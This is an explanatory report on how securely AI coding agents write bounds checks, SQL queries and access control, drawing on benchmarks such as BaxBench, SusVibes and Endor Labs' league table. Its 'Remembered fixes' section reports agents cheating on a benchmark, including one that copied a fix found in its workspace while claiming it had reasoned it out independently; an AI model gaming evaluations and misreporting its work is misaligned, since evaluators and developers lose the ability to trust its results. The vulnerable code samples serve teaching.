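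Those models are from 2025. The newest evidence comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent had to write the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was less secure in one version than in the other. It might lack a bounds check, for example. The share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was less secure.

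The researchers chose places where similar code existed, so the average effect on everyday tasks is probably smaller. They also tested only whether the project compiled and withstood one known exploit, so some of the "secure" answers may not have worked. Still, the difference within pairs is large, and it makes sense because an agent that doesn't know the right bound has good reason to look at how the rest of the project handles it. When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time, so they could usually recognise the danger but had not acted on it while writing.

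### Libraries and compilers that add the check

Programmers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the size with the data. In C++, a `std::vector` or `std::string` stores its own length, and a `std::span` combines a pointer with a length, so a function that receives a span always has the buffer's length. However, C++ has traditionally not checked the index in an expression such as `v[i]`, even though the vector's size is available.

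A hardened standard library adds that check. C++26, the next version of the language, defines what such a library must do. WG21's *Standard library hardening*, a proposal to the C++ standards committee, requires the index of a span to be smaller than the span's size and requires a hardened library to detect any violation. Dargo (2026) notes in *C++26* that all three major libraries already have hardening modes, but that these modes differ. In GCC's standard library, defining `_GLIBCXX_ASSERTIONS` turns on the new checks, according to Sourceware's *libstdc++: Define feature test macros for hardened implementation*. The protection therefore depends on the build settings as well as the code the model writes.

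Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that library hardening slowed the company's services by only 0.30% on average, partly because the compiler removes checks that it can prove unnecessary. A few speed-critical pieces of code remain exempt after review. The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and crashes from invalid memory access fell by 30%. But a hardened library checks only its own types. If AI-generated code passes a vector's raw pointer to `memcpy`, the library can't check the bounds of the copy.

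C has no such types in its standard library. Apple's answer is a compiler extension called `-fbounds-safety`, in which the programmer states the size in the function's declaration. Na (2023), in *-fbounds-safety*, demonstrates it with an off-by-one error in a loop much like this one:

```c
void reset_scores(int *__counted_by(n) scores, size_t n)
{
    size_t k = 0;
    while (k <= n) {       /* should be < */
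        scores[k] = 0;
        k++;
    }
}
```

The annotation `__counted_by(n)` means that `scores` has `n` elements. The compiler inserts a test before each write, so the program stops when `k` reaches `n` instead of writing past the end. Without the annotation, the code doesn't compile. Clang's *Adoption Guide for -fbounds-safety* shows the error message, which states that the pointer may refer to only a single element. This is useful for a coding agent because it finds out about a missing bound immediately. The annotation also puts the buffer's size where the next model to edit the function will read it.

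Na reports an average slowdown of 5.1% on two sets of test programs, with individual results from 1% faster to 29% slower. Programmers had to change 2.7% of the lines. These test programs use pointers unusually heavily, so the average is probably higher than it would be for ordinary software. On iOS, Apple found no measurable effect on starting the phone or opening apps, and a slowdown of about 1% in audio processing. Apple uses the extension in millions of lines of C, but other projects can't yet rely on it. In December 2025, the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Security features status update* (2025) listed it as in progress for the Clang compiler and missing from GCC. Both compilers already accepted the `counted_by` annotation, which some of their existing checks can use.

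When one of these automatic checks fails, the program usually stops. That is much better than letting an attacker become an administrator, but anyone who can send a bad packet can still take the server down. Code that reads untrusted input therefore also needs its own check, so that it can reject the packet and continue.

### When the model can choose the language

Languages such as Rust, Go, Java and Python check bounds by default. In Rust, the function from the beginning of this section could look like this:

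```rust
fn read_name(pkt: &[u8]) -> Option<&[u8]> {
    let len = u32::from_be_bytes(pkt.get(..4)?.try_into().ok()?) as usize;
    pkt.get(4..)?.get(..len)
}
```

A Rust slice, written `&[u8]`, stores its length. Its `get` method returns nothing if the requested range doesn't fit, and so does the function. If the model used the shorter form `pkt[4..4 + len]`, a false length would stop the program but could not expose or overwrite other memory. Sums can still overflow in Rust and Go, but both languages check the resulting index before using it.

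The US government officially recommends memory-safe languages for new software where feasible. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows, issued with the FBI in February 2025, calls these vulnerabilities "unforgivable defects" because effective ways to prevent them are well known. For existing software, the agencies recommend a gradual transition that eventually moves the most privileged and exposed code to a memory-safe language. In the meantime, they advise manufacturers to turn on compiler protections and test with sanitisers and fuzzers. They also warn that programmers can switch off some languages' safety guarantees, and that a safe component doesn't fix unsafe libraries around it.

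A model's choice of language can itself be a secure default. If somebody asks for a new program that reads packets and doesn't name a language, the model can choose Rust or Go, which makes most of the errors in this section impossible or much less harmful. If the request is for another function in a C project, the model has to write C. The best it can do then is follow the project's safest conventions, such as its size-carrying types or annotations, and find the true size of each buffer. Some existing projects, such as the Linux kernel, now accept Rust alongside C, so a new component might use either.

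Existing C code may also become easier to replace. In 2023, Na argued for adding checks to C partly because rewriting it takes so much effort. But *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes how AI agents rewrote 24 widely used C libraries in Rust within a few months, including the image library libpng. The new versions work as direct replacements and are safer against memory errors. The researchers also gave the agents earlier bugs other than memory errors to avoid, but a single search by another agent found that, on average, several of these had been reintroduced in each library.

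## Authenticated endpoints and access control

A program has to establish who is making a request (authentication) and then decide whether that person may do what they ask, such as read a particular invoice (authorisation). Code that authenticates users but doesn't check their permissions can look finished. The program needs these checks in any language, whereas choosing Rust over C rules out most memory errors.

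### Securing an invoice route

Suppose a small firm's customers view their invoices at addresses such as `/invoices/1042`. This route, the function that answers requests to those addresses, returns an invoice by number:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT id, amount, address FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
        (invoice_id,)).fetchone()
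    if row is None:
        abort(404)
    return jsonify(dict(row))
```

The query uses a parameter, which prevents SQL injection, but anyone on the internet can download every invoice by requesting invoice 1, then 2, and so on. This weakness is CWE-306, "Missing Authentication for Critical Function".

One more line adds a login check:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
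def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    ...
```

When a customer logs in, the server gives their browser a cookie that is hard to forge, and `login_required` turns away requests without a valid one. This stops strangers from reading the invoices, but Alice, a customer, can still change 1042 to 1043 in the address and read Bob's invoice. This is authorisation bypass through a key the user controls (CWE-639), which security engineers also call an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

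To prevent it, the query has to include the owner:

```python
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT id, amount, address FROM invoices "
        "WHERE id = ? AND owner_id = ?",
        (invoice_id, current_user.id)).fetchone()
```

If Alice now asks for Bob's invoice, the database finds no matching row and she gets the same "not found" reply as for an invoice that doesn't exist. `current_user.id` comes from the login cookie. If the code took the owner's ID from the web address instead, Alice could enter Bob's. Long random invoice numbers would make guessing harder, but they can leak through forwarded links and logs, so they don't replace the ownership check.

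### Why a login check often passes for secure

The login-only version has a visible security feature and passes the obvious tests. Alice can open her invoice when she is logged in and can't when she is logged out. The website shows her links only to her own invoices, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the flaw. To find it, a tester needs two accounts and has to request one customer's invoice while logged in as the other.

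Static analysers have the same difficulty, and *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke et al., 2026) uses a very similar invoice route to explain why. An analyser can check that a route has a guard, but whether it is the right guard depends on what the application is for. The researchers collected 30 access-control vulnerabilities that open-source projects had disclosed since 2025. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them, and an AI agent that searched the code without a set procedure found 3. The same model found 19 when the researchers' system made it go through the routes one at a time, infer what each should guarantee and look for a request that would break the guarantee. The applications had a median of 220 routes, so an agent without a set procedure can easily miss the faulty one.

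Even a check that mentions ownership can be worthless. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, set out four conditions for a valid check. It must act for the authenticated caller, concern the object that the code is about to access, end the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation, so that permission to read doesn't allow deletion. It must also come before the access on every path through the code. They found a violation in a popular business-intelligence platform, in the code that deletes a user's access token. Translated to the invoice route, the mistake looks like this:

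```python
record = {"id": invoice_id, "owner_id": current_user.id}
if not permitted(current_user, "read", record):
    abort(403)
```

The code never looks up the invoice's real owner. It builds a record that names the caller as the owner and then checks whether the caller may read it, so the check always passes. On the real platform, any user who learned the ID of someone else's token could delete that token and break every automated job that relied on it. When the researchers asked a language model to look for authorisation flaws in this endpoint, it reported none. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired endpoints, the model alone flagged 46.7% of the vulnerable versions. Their tool, FLINT, which uses the same model but traces where each value in a check comes from, flagged 85.2%.

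### A rule that the request often omits

Binding a value in an SQL query is right in every application, but each application defines its own rule for access. Duarte and colleagues write this rule as a relation, permitted(u, r), which is true when user u may act on resource r. The login-only invoice route would be correct unchanged in a company where all employees share the invoices and only employees have accounts.

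The same access can even change from a feature to a vulnerability within one product. Lovable, a platform that builds web applications from chat instructions, was originally designed to let other people read the source code and chat history of any "public" project, according to its *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). The company removed this access during 2025, partly because many users thought "public" referred only to the finished website. In February 2026, a faulty update restored it for any logged-in user with a link to the project. Researchers reported the problem, but the contractors who screened the reports closed them because their documentation still described the access as intended.

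The prompt "Write an endpoint that returns an invoice by number" leaves several authorisation decisions open. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three levels at which authorisation can fail. At the function level, for example, only bookkeepers may issue refunds. At the object level, a customer may read only their own invoices. At the property level, the customer may correct the address on an invoice but not the amount. A model can infer some of this from a column called `owner_id` or from neighbouring routes, but the column doesn't show whether support staff may also read the invoice.

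Models can also omit a rule that is written down. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) studied models that translate written policies into Rego, a language for access rules. With the baseline method, the models left the ownership condition out of 60% of the policies that depended on it. A typical mistake was to turn "the assigned nurse" into a rule that admits every nurse. A more detailed request would therefore help, but it would not guarantee a correct check.

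Authentication also differs from the other two idioms because it changes how other programs call the endpoint. Users of the invoice route won't notice whether its query is parameterised unless they attack it or enter a name that breaks an unparameterised query, such as one with an apostrophe. But adding a login check breaks a nightly script that downloads invoices until someone gives it credentials, and it breaks any functional test that calls the route without logging in. A payment company's server that reports completed payments can't fill in a login form, so it needs another way to prove its identity, such as a signature on each message. Whether a model should add a login that nobody requested is therefore debatable, but it should almost always bind a query's values.

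### When browsers query the database directly

In the invoice example, only the Python server connects to the database. Many newer applications have no such server. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, provides an interface that lets code in the browser read and write tables directly. The browser sends a key that identifies the application. This key is public by design, and anyone can copy it from the page. A visitor can also rewrite the query. If the page requests Alice's invoices, she can change it to request every customer's invoices.

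The ownership check therefore has to be in the database. PostgreSQL's row-level security attaches a condition to a table and applies it to every query from ordinary users:

```sql
alter table invoices enable row level security;

create policy "customers can read their own invoices"
on invoices for select to authenticated
using ((select auth.uid()) = owner_id);
```

Here `auth.uid()` is the ID in the caller's verified login token. Alice can still request every invoice, but the database returns only the rows whose `owner_id` matches her ID. If the developer enables row-level security but writes no policy, users like Alice get no rows.

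A policy can also exist without restricting anything. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) warns against `using (true)` on sensitive tables, since this condition holds for every row. If such a policy applies to logged-in users, it has the same flaw as the invoice route that checks only for a login. Row-level security also can't hide part of a row. If each invoice contains a private note about the customer, the developer has to move the notes to another table or restrict access to that column separately.

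### The Lovable vulnerability

Lovable's applications used this design, and many lacked adequate policies. Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, discovered the problem in March 2025 while examining a Lovable-built site, when a modified query returned the whole `users` table, with about 500 email addresses (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*).

Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that visited 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, recorded the database requests each homepage made, and altered them to retrieve everything. It found 303 endpoints with inadequate policies, in 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. The script looked only at homepages, so it would have missed tables that an application uses only after login. It also couldn't distinguish a leaked table from one the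 owner meant to publish. The true share of vulnerable projects could therefore be higher or lower.

Lovable released a security scanner in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a policy existed, so `using (true)` would presumably have satisfied it. In May, Palmer returned to the first site and found that its restrictions applied to logged-in users but not to requests without a login token. Palmer could therefore read other users' records and add a new one marked as paid, bypassing the site's payment system.

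The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), covers Lovable up to 15 April 2025 and classifies the weakness as incorrect authorisation (CWE-863). The corresponding entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates the severity 9.3 out of 10. NVD marks the vulnerability as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. This is a weak basis for security, even if it may describe the contract fairly. Palmer suspected that many of these customers didn't fully understand row-level security, and people who don't understand a policy can't check whether it is right.

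### Closed unless marked public

The `login_required` line is an opt-in protection, because a route is open unless somebody adds it. Under deny-by-default routing, a route is closed unless somebody marks it as public. In Flask, a developer can arrange this with a few lines that run before every request:

```python
def public(view):
    view.public = True
    return view

@app.before_request
def closed_unless_public():
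    view = app.view_functions.get(request.endpoint)
    if not getattr(view, "public", False) and not current_user.is_authenticated:
        abort(401)

@app.get("/login")
@public
def login_page():
    ...
```

Requiring login by default makes a model's omissions easier to notice. When routes are open by default and the model omits `login_required`, the route still works, so the mistake may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. If login is required by default, omitting `public` from the login page stops it from loading, and the developer finds out the first time they try it. A reviewer can also search the project for `@public` to get a short list of open routes, whereas a missing `login_required` is hard to search for.

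This enforces only authentication, so on its own it would make every open route require only a login. Row-level security can extend the same principle to ownership, because a table with no policy returns no rows. Supabase (2026) reports that it now enables row-level security automatically on tables that developers create in its dashboard. Tables that other tools create need an extra setting.

Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) announced a further change in April 2026. Previously, browsers could reach every new table in the default part of the database as soon as it existed. Under the new default, a developer must first grant access. This has applied to new projects since 30 May, and Supabase planned to extend it to existing projects on 30 October. Supabase says it made the change because people used to review each new table, but AI agents now create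 many tables with nobody checking.

When a grant is missing, the database returns an error containing the exact command to fix it, so that an agent can correct the problem itself. But in Supabase's example, the command gives read access to `anon`, the role for visitors who haven't logged in. An agent that runs it just to clear the error could expose the table to everyone unless row-level security is on. Supabase therefore tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the policy as one unit.

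A default also has to cover every way into the application. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which the security company DryRun had three coding agents build a multiplayer racing game. All three wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests, but none applied it to the game's WebSocket connections, which stay open so the browser and server can exchange messages at any time. Some frameworks handle WebSockets separately from ordinary routes, so a rule like the one above might have missed them too.

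### The chance that every endpoint is protected

An attacker needs only one open endpoint. Suppose an application has 20 that should require a login, and a model adds the check to each with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 have it is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

If a model adds the access check to each endpoint independently with a probability of 0.97, about 46% of applications with 20 endpoints will have at least one open endpoint. With 220 endpoints, the median number of routes in the applications that Duarte and colleagues studied, the probability that every endpoint is protected falls to about 0.1%. For 95% of the 20-endpoint applications to be fully protected, the model would have to add each check with a probability of about 0.997.

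Real failures are unlikely to be independent. The same model writes all the endpoints, often by copying its own earlier code, and the result depends on how the failures cluster. In each row of this table, the average endpoint still has a 97% chance of protection:

| How the failures occur | Applications with all 20 endpoints protected |
|---|---|
| Independently | 54% |
| All together: 3% of applications have no checks at all | 97% |
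| Mixed: 2% of applications have no checks, and the rest have independent failures | 80% |
| Always on the same endpoint, which has a check in 40% of applications | 40% |

When failures cluster in the same applications, fewer applications are vulnerable, but those that are may be completely open. The last row gives the lowest figure possible at this average. DryRun's WebSocket findings resemble that case because the agents protected the familiar routes and repeatedly missed an unusual one. This pattern leaves fewer applications safe, but one targeted test could catch most of the failures. A developer can't tell from an average rate of 97% which of these situations applies.

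Deny-by-default routing makes the failures occur together. If the model sets up the central check with probability 0.97 and marks only the right routes as public, 97% of applications have all 20 endpoints protected. The other 3% are entirely open, which is much easier to notice than one open route among 20.

### Tests on whole applications

In late 2025, the security firm Tenzai ran the clearest comparison of injection and access control. Five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin) each built three web applications from the same specifications, for a total of 15 programs. The prompts described the required functions but gave no security guidance. Tenzai then looked for vulnerabilities with static analysers and AI hacking agents, and people verified every finding. The abstract of Tenzai's talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) reports 70 vulnerabilities, while SecurityWeek's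 *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69.

None of the 15 programs had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting vulnerability. The agents consistently used parameterised queries, and although they often failed to sanitise user input, the frameworks they used escaped it on display. The agents did much worse at authorisation, where they handled simple rules reasonably well but struggled as the rules became more complex. The prompts described these rules in detail, so missing information can't explain all of the failures.

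Tenzai's explanation is that agents do well where a standard, built-in protection exists, and another of its results fits this. One application had to fetch a web address supplied by the user, and all five agents let users direct the server to any address, possibly including machines on its private network. As with invoices, which addresses to allow depends on the application, so no library can supply the rule. Tenzai found no SQL injection in the 15 programs, but with such a small sample the true rate could still be as high as about 18% of applications (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, assuming the programs are independent).

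DryRun's test used somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The agents built the racing game and an application for tracking children's allergies, and submitted their work in 30 changes. DryRun reported at least one security issue in 26 of them. Broken access control was the most widespread type. All three agents produced it in both applications, mostly as endpoints that allowed destructive or sensitive operations without a login. DryRun sells the tool that identified the issues, and Help Net Security doesn't mention any independent check of them.

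A third company, Xint, tested new applications and one large existing application, which an AI had moved to a modern framework and tried to make more secure. Xint reports in *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* that it confirmed every finding was exploitable. Of 434 flaws, 88 concerned authorisation, while injection "barely showed up", according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*. Xint had expected far more flaws of both kinds, so models may be improving at both.

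Insecure direct object references made up 11% of the flaws in Xint's small new applications and 28% in the large one. Xint concludes that detailed authorisation becomes less reliable as an application grows. This is plausible because more routes mean more chances to forget a check. However, the comparison includes only one large application, which also differed from the others in its age and original code.

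Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, reports an even sharper contrast from 730 short coding tasks. The models' answers were 0% secure for "insecure authentication" and 100% secure for one type of memory error. These extremes mean little, because the study divided its 75 authentication tasks among 45 categories, fewer than two per category on average, and used automated detectors to judge the answers.

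The contrast between injection and access control is also less clear in deployed applications. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* audited 200 of them and found that injection and broken access control were both among the main problems.

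## How secure defaults are measured, and where models stand

The tests of whole applications are hard to compare because each company defined a flaw differently. For example, Xint confirmed that every finding was exploitable, while DryRun reported what its own tool identified. Any measure of how often a model writes secure defaults also depends on this definition. To find flaws, researchers usually either run a static analyser over the code or run the program and attack it.

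### Reading the code or attacking the program

A static analyser such as CodeQL maps how data moves through a program. To find SQL injection, it marks the places where untrusted input enters, such as `request.args`, and the places where it can do harm, such as `db.execute`. It then reports any path between them that doesn't pass through a safeguard it recognises. This takes few resources and works on code that no test reaches.

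Analysers can raise false alarms and miss real flaws. A simple analyser may flag the allow-list for sort columns, which is safe, because it detects only that a string is pasted into a query. The manual audit by Kordonsky and colleagues found false alarms from both CodeQL and Semgrep. An analyser can miss a flaw because it doesn't recognise where the input comes from, and a missing ownership check may leave no dangerous pattern for it to find. CodeQL and Semgrep missed every access-control vulnerability that Duarte and colleagues collected, so if researchers ranked models with these tools alone, every model would look good at authorisation.

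An executed exploit ignores how the code is written. For the customer lookup, it could be as short as this:

```python
def test_injection(logged_in_client):
    # the test database holds Alice and Bob
    reply = logged_in_client.get(
        "/customers", query_string={"name": "' OR '1'='1"})
    assert "bob@example.com" not in reply.text
```

If the attack returns Bob's address, the program is vulnerable. If it doesn't, we know only that this attack failed. A program that deletes the word `OR` from the name before pasting it into the query would pass the test, although the `UNION` attack on the staff table would still work. A program that binds the name correctly but has an injection flaw in its sort parameter would also pass, because the test doesn't check that parameter.

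Exploits are also more work to write. The tester must know the program's addresses and message formats in advance and be able to tell from outside whether an attack succeeded.

### BaxBench: one set of attacks for 14 frameworks

BaxBench, by Vero and colleagues, tests whether models can write small web backends that work and are secure. Each of its 28 scenarios describes a backend and specifies its exact addresses and message formats. The model has to write the whole backend in a given framework. Each scenario is paired with 14 frameworks across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks. Since every correct solution to a scenario answers the same requests, the same functional tests and exploits work in all 14 frameworks. The exploits cover 13 types of weakness, including SQL injection and incorrect authorisation, but no memory errors.

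BaxBench measures defaults directly because the prompt in the basic version of each task doesn't mention security. In the 2025 paper, the best functional pass rate was 62% and the best secure pass rate was 35%. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so these scores are a historical baseline.

Vero and colleagues repeated the tasks with two kinds of reminder. The generic reminder was an instruction to follow security best practices. The "oracle" reminder listed the weaknesses relevant to the scenario, which a real user would rarely know beforehand. The reminders made working programs more likely to be secure, but could also make programs less likely to work. For example, a model might break a login while rewriting it to be more secure. The secure pass rate therefore improved less than the improvement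 in security alone would suggest.

Models also wrote fewer correct and secure programs in less popular frameworks, even though the scenarios were identical. We would expect this if secure defaults depend partly on how often the safe form appears in the model's training data for that framework. Secure programs were only 5.9% longer on average, so the extra length is unlikely to explain why models omit safeguards.

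BaxBench tasks begin with an empty folder. CWEval (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has smaller tasks. Each asks for a short piece of code in a single file, and its tests run the code to check both function and security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks and reports that a CWEval solution takes about ten lines and that the tasks cover 31 types of weakness. Such short tasks are good for testing whether a model uses a familiar idiom, but they can't show whether an agent would find the right check somewhere in a large project.

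### SusVibes: features that people once got wrong

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, SusVibes, to test agents on large projects. Each task starts from a vulnerability that the developers of an open-source Python project once fixed. The researchers return to the version just before the fix and delete the feature that contained the flaw. An AI agent, instructed not to mention security, then writes a request for the missing feature. The agent under test receives the project and this request. Its solution has to pass both the project's functional tests and the security tests that accompanied the original fix.

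Filtering about 20,000 records of fixed vulnerabilities left 186 tasks. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions change 175 lines on average.

Three of the agents' mistakes show how varied the requirements are:

- In buildbot, which automates software builds, an agent wrote a redirect that copied the target address into a response header without removing line breaks. An attacker could use a line break to add a header of their own and set a cookie in the victim's browser.
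- In a session library for the aiohttp web framework, an agent read the time at which a session began but never compared it with the maximum age. A stolen login cookie would therefore work indefinitely.
- In the Django web framework, an agent's password check returned early for accounts without a usable password. By timing the replies, an attacker could work out which usernames exist.

A competent reviewer would probably catch the missing comparison. The timing flaw is much harder to notice, and many experienced developers would miss it too.

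Zhao and colleagues kept a task in SusVibes only if the project's old, vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. The human developers' original code would therefore have a secure pass rate of 0%. The benchmark's rates measure how often an agent avoids a mistake that a developer has already made. They can't show that agents write less secure code than people, and they don't estimate how much everyday AI-generated code is vulnerable.

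Tests taken from a historical fix can also be too strict, as in the NocoBase example, where secure solutions failed because their SQL differed from the original. Five software engineers therefore reviewed the SusVibes security tests. They judged that 6.5% depended on details of the original fix, and that another 44.0% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. They then revised these tests, and 14 of the 200 candidate tasks dropped out.

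### Working out the 79.3%

The combination with the highest functional pass rate was Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, in an agent program called SWE-agent. It had a functional pass rate of 57.0% and a secure pass rate of 11.8%. Both are shares of all 186 tasks, so we need to divide them to find the share of working solutions that were vulnerable:

1 − 11.8 / 57.0 = 0.793, or 79.3%.

Of the 106 solutions that worked, 22 were also secure. The other 84 would have looked finished to a developer who ran only the functional tests. The 11.8% is the share of all solutions that both worked and were secure. The remaining 88.2% is not a vulnerability rate, because it includes the 43.0% that didn't work.

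Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* reports that an earlier version of the benchmark gave 61% and 10.5% for the same combination. Some articles still use those figures. In the current paper, the secure pass rates of the 12 combinations ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%, with Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent scoring highest.

The feature requests don't mention security, but Zhao and colleagues added a line to every prompt telling the agent to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The results therefore don't quite measure secure defaults, and they might have been worse without that line.

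The researchers then tried two stronger hints on Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. In "self-selection", the agent received a list of weaknesses and had to choose the relevant ones before writing code. In the "oracle" condition, the prompt named the correct weakness.

| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
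| Self-selection | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29.0% |
| Oracle | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27.3% |

Naming the weakness raised the number of secure solutions from 22 to 28, a small gain that could be partly due to chance. Self-selection made the working solutions more secure, but fewer solutions worked. Some that had been correct and secure under the general reminder stopped working, possibly because the agent focused on security and neglected other requirements.

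The agent was also poor at identifying the relevant weaknesses. It picked an average of 7.2 per task, although most tasks had only one. Even so, its choices covered only 56% of the relevant weaknesses in tasks where its solution worked but was vulnerable, and 67% in tasks where its solution was secure.

### The newest scores

The most recent results on these tasks come from Endor Labs, a security company that ranks coding agents in a league table based on SusVibes. Endor has a commercial interest in the results. The page with the table, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, also advertises Endor's security product for coding agents, and low scores make that product look more necessary. Endor also works with OpenAI, whose models it ranks, on tools for fixing vulnerabilities. The tasks and tests come from university researchers, which limits Endor's influence, but Endor decides which solutions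 to disqualify.

Each entry combines a model with a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. Endor runs each combination once per task and, like Zhao and colleagues, tells the agent to follow security best practices. These are the leading entry from the spring and the main results since then:

| Model and harness | Reported in 2026 | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working solutions | Confirmed cheating cases |
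|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | June | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28.3% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | September | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | November | 64.8% | 36.9% | 56.9% | 63 |

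The Fable 5.1 row comes from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), published four days later, gives Fable 5.1 a secure pass rate of 36.9%, which differs from the figure in the table by one task. The Fable 5.2 scores come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The last column of that row counts solutions removed because the model recalled the original fix.

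Progress has been fast. In February, Endor ran Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent on these tasks and got a secure pass rate of 7.8%. By September, the best rate was almost five times as high. But more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still contained the old vulnerability, even after an explicit reminder about security.

Small differences between the top entries mean little. Endor's figures imply that each score is based on 179 tasks, so the margin of error on one run is about seven percentage points either way. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were at most six tasks (3.4 percentage points) apart.

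Haynes (2026) draws a further conclusion from these numbers in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, also published by Endor. The working solutions of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were secure at almost the same rate, 42.9% and 41.5%, and Haynes suggests that this reflects the difficulty of the problem more than a weakness of either model. With about 150 working solutions each, however, the true rates could easily be ten points apart. Haynes's practical point is stronger. Although 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions were secure, a developer can't tell which ones without reviewing them all.

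Changing the harness can affect a model's score as much as switching to a new model. Fable 5.0 had a secure pass rate of 19.6% in Claude Code, while *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code* (Compagna, 2026) reports 29% for the same model in Cursor. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* discusses this comparison. Timeouts may explain part of the difference, since the Claude Code run had many, but a single score for Fable 5.0 would still be misleading.

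### Remembered fixes

SusVibes uses public vulnerabilities with public fixes, so a model may have seen both in training. Endor counts an agent as cheating if it recovers the known fix instead of working out its own. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that 137 of 182 confirmed cases were recall from training. The evidence included CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the task and long comments copied word for word from the original fix.

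Other agents found the answer in their workspace. For a task in the template library Mako, Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the library that already contained the fix and printed its source code. It wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had "reasoned out independently", then copied the function exactly. Compagna found no sign of an earlier draft. After Endor improved its checks for cheating and corrected some scoring errors, the model's secure pass rate in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

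Disqualifying recalled solutions is reasonable for predicting how an agent will handle new code, where there is no fix to remember. But a developer working on one of the tested projects wouldn't care where the secure version came from. Opus 5 had a secure pass rate of 32.4% without recalled solutions and 46.4% with them. Counting them would have put it ahead of Fable 5.1.

Endor keeps the disqualified tasks in the total, so a recalled solution counts as a failure. Fable 5.2 lost 63 solutions this way, which probably explains most of its apparent fall in functional pass rate, from 87.2% to 64.8%. If Endor left those tasks out of the total as well, Fable 5.2's secure pass rate would be between 48% and 57%, depending on how many of the 63 were among the 179 scored tasks, and Fable 5.1's would be about 40%. Fable 5.2 may well be more secure on unfamiliar code, although Endor describes the two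 models as level on security. We can't be sure, because the tasks Fable 5.2 didn't remember may differ in difficulty from those it did.

The checks may also miss some memorised fixes. A language model makes the final decision on suspicious cases, and an agent that reproduces the idea behind a memorised fix in different code leaves much less evidence. Compagna reviewed 16 flagged solutions by GPT-6 Astra and confirmed no cheating. This is partly because Codex restricts the agent to a workspace where it can't look up the fix on the web or in the project's history, though the restriction doesn't prevent the model from using a fix it has memorised.

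### How the three idioms compare

Neither BaxBench nor SusVibes allows a clean comparison of parameterised queries, bounds checks and authenticated endpoints. BaxBench doesn't test for memory errors. SusVibes covers 79 types of weakness, including SQL injection, out-of-bounds writes and missing authentication, but its projects are mainly in Python, where most code can't overflow a buffer. No SusVibes task is labelled CWE-862 (missing authorisation), which MITRE ranks fourth, although some have broader labels for the same kind of mistake.

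Dividing 186 tasks among so many weaknesses also leaves very few in each group. Zhao and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro did best at access control and Kimi K2 at cryptography. When they split the access-control tasks by type of application, the shares of secure solutions included 0%, 33.3% and 50%, each probably based on two or three solutions. Rankings based on groups this small could change completely with another run.

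The best available evidence for each idiom therefore comes from different tests:

| Idiom | BaxBench | SusVibes and the Endor league | Results from other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query | Exploits for SQL injection | Included | No exploitable SQL injection in Tenzai's 15 applications |
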